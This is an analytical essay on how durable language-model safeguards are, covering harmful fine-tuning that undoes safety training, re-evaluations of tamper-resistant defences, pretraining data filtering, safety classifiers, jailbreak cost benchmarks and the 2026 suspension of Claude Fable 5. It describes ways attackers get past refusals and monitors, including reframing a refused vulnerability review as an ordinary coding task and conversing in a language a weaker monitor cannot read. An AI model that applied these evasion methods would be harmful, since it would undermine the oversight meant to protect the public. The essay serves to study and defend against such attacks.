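*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, based on data compression, for why a small amount of further training can undo so much safety fine-tuning. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model is therefore equivalent to searching for a code that makes the training data as short as possible. If one code of limited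 size has to cover several datasets, fitting the largest one saves the most space.

Call the pretraining data D₁, the safety data D₂ and the new data D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, which is very large, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, which is very small. The theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the new training changes the model's fit to the safety data roughly 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

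Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker one stretches further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

|Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and plays the part of the spring's stiffness. ΔD_KL is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset, and plays the part of the stretch. The small safety dataset is the weak spring.

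The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, but developers train in stages, and the last stage usually includes only the new data. It also assumes that the datasets are independent, though harmful examples are hardly independent of safety data, since they train nearly the opposite behavior. Finally, it assumes that the datasets' probabilities follow Pareto distributions (a few large values and many small ones) with identical parameters.

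The paper defines the normalised measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but the text treats a higher value as a worse fit. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports their direction, and evidence for the direction has to come from the experiments.

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points along the way. For each pair of saved versions, they trained the later one on the earlier one's answers, and the earlier one on the later one's. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

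The second experiment is more convincing. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The same pattern appeared when the team trained on positive film reviews, then on negative ones.

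The initial drop was also steeper for larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and for versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. Larger models may just learn faster from any new examples, so the Qwen result can be explained without elasticity. The TinyLlama result fits the theory better because the model's size stayed the same.

When the team reversed the film experiment and taught the negative style first, the models were elastic in that direction too. So if the theory is right, language models easily lose any habit they learned from comparatively little data, and have no particular resistance to safety.

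### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024, two groups tried to build safeguards that would survive further training by an attacker. One, RepNoise, trains a model until its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The other method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It first scrambles the model's activations on a dangerous subject such as bioweapons. It then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that the scrambling survives the attacks. According to the paper's conclusion, TAR is the first method to prove robust under the tests the paper considered.

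*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the developers' own tests with the published models, code and settings, but ran each attack five times with the training data in a different random order. At two of the three learning rates tested against RepNoise, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

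TAR failed in the same way. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on four-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. After 1,000 steps of further training (a step is one update of the parameters), it scored over 60% in the best run of each of three attacks, close to the original model's score. According to the re-evaluation, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps, though the paper's abstract mentions only hundreds. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a defence that usually works isn't enough.

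The re-evaluation also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the defence made the first few steps of training unstable, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. A routine change of settings stabilised those steps and removed most of the protection. Many defences for image models had failed for a similar reason.

TAR also damaged the model. Its score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did. In later tests by Hossain and colleagues, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's general knowledge score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

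Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did help against weaker training. With at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Those conditions are closer to what a careless customer would do than a determined attacker, but protection against careless customers is still useful.

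Developers of such defences could rate them the way safes are rated, a practice Qi and colleagues describe in their re-evaluation. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it isn't assumed to be unbreakable. A language model could similarly be rated to withstand a stated amount of training with stated methods, as long as the testers had really tried to beat it.

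### Leaving the knowledge out

If further training tends to bring back what a model learned in pretraining, developers can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without the text most relevant to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small language model checked the flagged documents during the final stage of training and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Ji and colleagues had thought that cleaning pretraining data would work but require too many resources, and this result suggests they overestimated the resources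 needed.

The team used harmless questions about related biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second test that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

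The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards had lasted a few hundred steps at most. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but it didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

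| Safeguard | Further training it reportedly withstood | Result of a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 10,000 harmful examples | Failed in some reruns of the same attack |
| TAR | Up to 5,000 steps | Failed in some reruns of 1,000 steps |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Failed when the attacker also put the missing facts in the prompt |

Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle, because the biology datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Data about actual weapons should be even harder to obtain, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

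Filtering has two other weaknesses. A filtered model can use dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt, so a search tool could supply what the training left out. Adding circuit breakers helped with this, until the attacker combined further training with text in the prompt, which defeated every defence in the study. (Anyone who can find the text can also read it without a model, so the model may not add much in such cases.)

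Filtering training data also seems to work for harmful knowledge but not for harmful behavior. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude, or to try to comply with a harmful request, from almost any text, because neither takes precise knowledge. Facts about virology come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove. The models in the study were fairly weak, however, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

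### Do jailbreaks and fragile refusals share a cause?

Jailbreaks bypass a model's refusals, and further training weakens or removes them. Both work because the model can still produce harmful content. The finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply is consistent with this, since such a small change should be easy to avoid or undo. If the two problems share a cause, safeguards that leave the harmful ability in place should fail against both attacks, and removing that ability should help against both.

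*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested defences designed to survive harmful training against two attacks that need few resources and no training. Attack success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Circuit breakers failed against both adapted prompts and further training, while filtering the pretraining data helped against both. On average, models trained on filtered data resisted automatically generated prompts better than models with circuit breakers, but did worse when the prompt contained sample questions and answers.

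This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether attacks stop working once the dangerous knowledge is gone. The result supports the view that a model will remain open to attack if it keeps a harmful ability and is only trained to withhold it, but the test covered only one subject and one size of model.

The two attacks can differ in difficulty even though they share a cause. Someone writing a jailbreak has to find a text that works on fixed parameters, while someone who can train the model can use the gradient to change the parameters directly. A developer could make jailbreaks very hard to find and still have a model that stops refusing after a few steps of training, so resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that safety fine-tuning will survive further training.

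The shared cause also doesn't explain every attack. The prompt injections that Shah and colleagues tested were only meant to elicit a harmless word, so no filter on dangerous knowledge would have prevented them. Misclassifying a picture of a pig doesn't involve withheld information either.

Some of this fragility would exist in any system whose users can rewrite it. Anyone with the source code of an ordinary program can delete its password check, but that doesn't make programming inherently insecure. Neural networks are unusual because their safeguards can disappear by accident. Training a model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals, whereas adding a feature to a program doesn't normally disable its password check. A plausible reason is that a network stores its refusals and its other abilities in the same parameters, so changing one affects the other.

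### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a dangerous version. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can do none of this, and the old copies keep working even if it releases a safer version. Attackers can also use methods nobody had thought of when the developer tested the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many to compromise them.

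Refusals in an open model still protect ordinary users from harmful answers they didn't want. But anyone with modest skill can remove them, so they should count for very little when a developer decides whether the model is safe to release. The developer has to assess what the model could do without them.

In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could be made. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classes as high biological risk. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* had found no public sign that developers of open models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards.

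OpenAI's test was reassuring because gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and a stronger model might not pass. Thinking Machines Lab, which released two open models in 2026, is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company also favours releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option the evidence supports, because a release can't be undone. Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still change the model.

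The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open models trail closed ones by about six months and argues that this delay would leave time to prepare if open models threatened to escape human control. It considers deliberate misuse by people more troubling. Six months may be long enough to discover a dangerous ability in a closed model and keep it out of the next open one, but the delay doesn't make the open models people already have any safer.

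## Have language models become harder to jailbreak?

A company that keeps its model's parameters private can add defences around the model, so a harmful request has to get past more than the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These should make Fable harder to misuse for those tasks, even though the neural network is the same. If language models have become harder to jailbreak, the reason may be better refusals, better safeguards around the model, or both. Only better refusals would show that the network itself has become less vulnerable.

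### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making a model larger does little by itself to protect it. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models that differed about a thousandfold in size, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models weren't consistently more robust unless they had undergone adversarial training. During that training, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but each example took more computing power.

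Howe and colleagues also found that using more computing power for an attack steadily raised its success rate against every model they tested. When attackers and defenders both used more, attackers gained more. In a later version of the study, the team suggested that adversarial training of very large models might eventually give defenders the advantage, but this is a long extrapolation because the models they tested were small by current standards.

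Letting models reason for longer has helped more. In OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early reasoning models spent on each answer and how much effort the attacker made. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against those attacks. More effort by the attacker raised the rate again, so the defender needed still more reasoning to keep it low.

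Longer reasoning didn't help with every request. Where the rules about harm were ambiguous, attackers could still find wordings that the rules arguably allowed, which suggests that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't make up for a vague one. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning itself, by getting the model to think less or to think about something useless. Timm and colleagues also say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, partly because a separate monitor can read the reasoning and step in before the model answers.

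Developers have also improved models' refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards. For one fixed set of tests, attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

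OpenAI's other jailbreak test was harder because attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training.

This comes close to the evidence needed to show that training can remove the weakness, because the model had no filters and faced unfamiliar attackers who adapted. It is good evidence that refusals can improve in ways that carry over to new attacks, but not that the weakness has gone, since Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks. The adaptive attackers also came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises (tests in which people or programs act as attackers), and outsiders might find approaches the company hadn't thought of.

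### How safety classifiers work

A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous, and the system blocks the text if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model. Some newer classifiers instead read the main model's internal activations.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's original design. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It might allow questions about household chemicals and forbid questions about making chemical weapons. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and a program varies them by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers use these examples to train two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt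 and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that likelihood gets too high.

Checking the answer helps because a request is much easier to disguise than a useful reply. When the designers tested the system on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the unguarded model.

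In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can catch answers that look harmless out of context. To save computing power, a cheap check screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The cheap check is a linear probe, which calculates

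estimate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations inside the main model, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model already calculates h to answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication per activation.

| | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
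| Added computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Red-teaming | about 3,700 hours in a public challenge | 1,700 hours |
| Breaks found | four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | one serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

On a service with a million requests a day, the first system would refuse about 3,800 extra requests and the second about 500. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The version in the public challenge was much more usable, and someone jailbroke it within a week.

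Ball and colleagues showed that a filter weaker than the model can fail to decode some requests. Monitors that read the model's activations may also help with these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the practical example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Timm and colleagues expect activation monitors to be harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, though they say developers have to calibrate and validate them.

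Fewer wrong refusals can simply mean a looser filter, so it matters what the developer changed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Even before that, the safeguards affected few sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

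### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report describes a 40-fold increase between two tests, six months apart, of systems protected against biological misuse. AISI says the experts broke the first system in ten minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took over seven hours because they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training in reasoning about safety rules, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

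Two tests can't establish a trend for the whole industry, and AISI itself describes the progress as uneven. Davies puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI suggests that biology may be easier to defend partly because some of the forbidden requests have few harmless uses, so a strict filter inconveniences few people. Some classifiers also cover only one kind of misuse, which leaves the rest of the model's abilities less protected.

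The number of hours spent testing a system means little unless we know how skilled the testers were. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts took about seven hours to break a well-defended system. The systems and the tests may have differed, so we can't use these times to calculate how much more skilled AISI's experts are. But they show why a large total of hours, mostly from people with ordinary skills, is weak evidence that a specialist would fail. AISI does expect that a novice would take far longer than its experts did, though.

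AISI found that models gave forbidden information under its universal jailbreaks almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A jailbreak could be harmless if it made the model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as programs automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI found that the search triggers the safeguards many times before it succeeds. A company might miss the attack if it looks at each conversation separately, but would have a good chance of noticing it by counting blocked requests across an account.

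### The FAR.AI test

FAR.AI's July 2026 test is the broadest comparison of closed models under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, such as ways to present, disguise or follow up a request. These can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer on each of four models.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Each combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested those that passed on all 72 requests in that field, and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of them.

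| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The lower limit of $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. For cyberattacks alone, Grok's figure was $24. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

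The gap in cost is also larger than the random search alone would suggest. About 6.3% of random combinations worked on Grok. None worked in 1,000 tries on Fable 5 or Sol, which implies with 95% confidence that their success rate is at most about 0.3%. That is at least a 21-fold difference, so the rest of the gap in cost must come from the price of each attempt or from other steps in the estimate. The expert-guided results support a larger difference of more than a hundredfold, since those combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok and at most about 0.6% of the time on the two stronger models.

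Some combinations could work even where the count is zero. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 of them. The automated scoring may also have missed some. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of answers but overlooked 23.6% of the real successes. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69%, too few to count as universal. The scoring rarely counted a failure as a success, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

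The test also excluded attacks that adapt to their target, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and the retest of twelve published defences shows how much excluding them could matter. A score of zero on this test means that a model resists well-known tricks and many new combinations of them.

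Results for older models suggest that the differences come from sustained work by particular companies. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, where the expert's combinations had produced ten for Grok 4.3. In the other fields, it did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. So a company's newer model isn't necessarily safer than its older one. Timm and colleagues say the most robust safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

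### A small chance and many attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

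A small increase in the share of attacks a model resists can mean an attacker needs many more attempts. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside material, the average share resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. By the same formula, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, up from 18. For chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan's figures imply only about 50 attempts.

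Real attempts aren't independent. If a filter reliably recognises a trick, repeating it 1,000 times may achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The averages also don't show differences between requests, some of which may always fail while others may succeed easily.

The defender can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. An attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts, so the limit works only if the company can link the accounts to each other or make new ones hard to get.

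### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that researchers can measure progress on jailbreaks well. Harm has no exact definition and attackers may type anything, so it isn't always clear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text but hasn't found an interesting weakness.

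Using another language model as the judge creates further problems. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that works on the model can also work on the judge, which then scores a dangerous answer as a failed attack. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence filters answers with the same judge that scores it. The defence is then guaranteed a perfect score because it blocks every answer the judge would count as harmful.

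Finding the worst possible attack has become harder too. A gradient calculation finds better attacks on images than people can, but according to Rando and colleagues, people still beat automated methods on text, as they did in the retest of twelve defences. AISI's automated attack of 2026 weakens that claim, though defenders still can't be sure that any search has found the worst case. Companies also update their models and filters without announcing it, so a second team may be testing a different system from the first. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July 2026, before Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, so that test can't confirm that the zero in biology still holds.

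A dispute in June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition of a jailbreak. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restrictions meant to prevent the model's use in cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to a researcher who claimed a jailbreak by saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company added that its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Both accounts could be true, since the refusals may have failed while the system as a whole still withheld anything dangerous. But a company that decides which outputs count as dangerous is judging its own product, and outsiders would need to see the outputs to check.

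It is also hard to measure how well a repair works. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique behind the model's June 2026 suspension "in over 99% of cases". At a block rate of exactly 99%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is evidence that Anthropic fixed that problem but does not measure the model's general resistance to jailbreaks.

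Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress. Their objections are a good reason to ignore small differences between models, or a success rate that falls from 5% to 3% under a new judge. The objections matter less when one model has 385 universal jailbreaks and another has none under the same scoring. The time experts need to jailbreak a model also depends less on an exact definition of harm, if the experts count only answers that would clearly help with something dangerous. Neither measure shows how a system would do against the worst possible attack, which is what Rando and colleagues most want to know.

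### Does a hundredfold difference refute inherent weakness?

All four models in FAR.AI's test are large neural networks that accept an enormous variety of inputs, learn by gradient descent and have to follow rules that nobody can state exactly. Because the models share these features, the companies' engineering can explain why one was so much easier to break than another, but the features can't. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* draws the same conclusion, calling security "a choice, not a limit of technology".

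That claim is too general, because the test covered only attacks that don't adapt. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including well-defended ones. The evidence is compatible with a weakness that all language models share, but that takes much more time and effort to exploit in some companies' models.

The difference is also stronger evidence about the systems than about the networks inside them. FAR.AI attacked each company's complete service, so its results can't separate a model's own refusals from the filters around it. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions that trigger no safeguards, so the dangerous abilities are probably still there. A model can therefore keep a harmful ability and still withstand 1,500 combinations of known attacks, at least with filters around it. OpenAI's tests of Astra without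 its filters are better evidence about the network itself.

The results do refute the stronger claim that safety measures are always trivial to defeat. That claim was close to true of many systems in 2023 and is still true of some, but an attacker now needs considerable skill, money or patience to get biological weapons advice from the best-defended ones. How much this protects the public depends partly on which other models are available, since someone who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5.

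## Can a government require a model that cannot be jailbroken?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, one of the best-defended language models, three days after releasing it because the US government had learned of a way around its safeguards. If every model can be jailbroken, a rule that treats any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would keep every model off the market.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

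On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

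On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. By the company's account, they gave it a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. without explaining the threat. Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them without a licence. This included foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),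 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department had never used this legal power before. Export control experts quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) doubted that it applied, because people use these models remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access.

Anthropic and the government then negotiated for about two and a half weeks. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safety classifier. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department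 could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Why officials acted

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, publicly made the administration's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass leading to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

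This is a strong argument. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. A company that calls such a model safe because of its safeguards should have to show that those safeguards work. Officials who learn of one flaw in them on a Thursday night can't know by Friday whether there are others.

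Another reason in Lutnick's letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic aimed to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find. That should stop most criminals, but an intelligence service has money and skilled staff, so safeguards that are good enough against ordinary misuse may not stop it.

Some Democrats shared the concern. Senator Mark Kelly said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, accepted that restrictions on such models may sometimes be justified, but wanted them to follow clear and consistent rules. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the export letter "standardless".

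It is hard to judge how good the government's evidence was. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre have since tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones, and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

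### How much the bypass unlocked

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to do much the same work as part of an ordinary programming task. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor. The company later ran the same tasks on weaker models, and many found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It tried at least eight models on the demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

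Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and it had asked Katie Moussouris, the outside expert whom reporters quoted most, to assess Amazon's findings. But many others agreed with her, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved and also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models.

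All this is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the flaws in the demonstration's code were already known. If the technique had worked on unfamiliar code with subtler flaws, Fable 5 might have found some that weaker models would miss, which is what officials feared. A better test would apply the technique to such code and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't describe a test like this.

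### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence also depended on where the bypass got through. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these blocked requests a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and only those that score 70 or more are dangerous. If the system blocks requests that score 70 or more, a trick that lowers scores by 25 lets through dangerous requests with original scores of up to 95. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same trick lets through no dangerous requests, because only those with original scores below 65 can pass. An attacker would need to lower scores by more than 30 to get a dangerous request through. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

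Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It says that every jailbreak reported by 30 June reached only the margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests. But even a large margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak.

A margin works best when danger increases steadily from one request to the next, and requests about software security are less orderly than that. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

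| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

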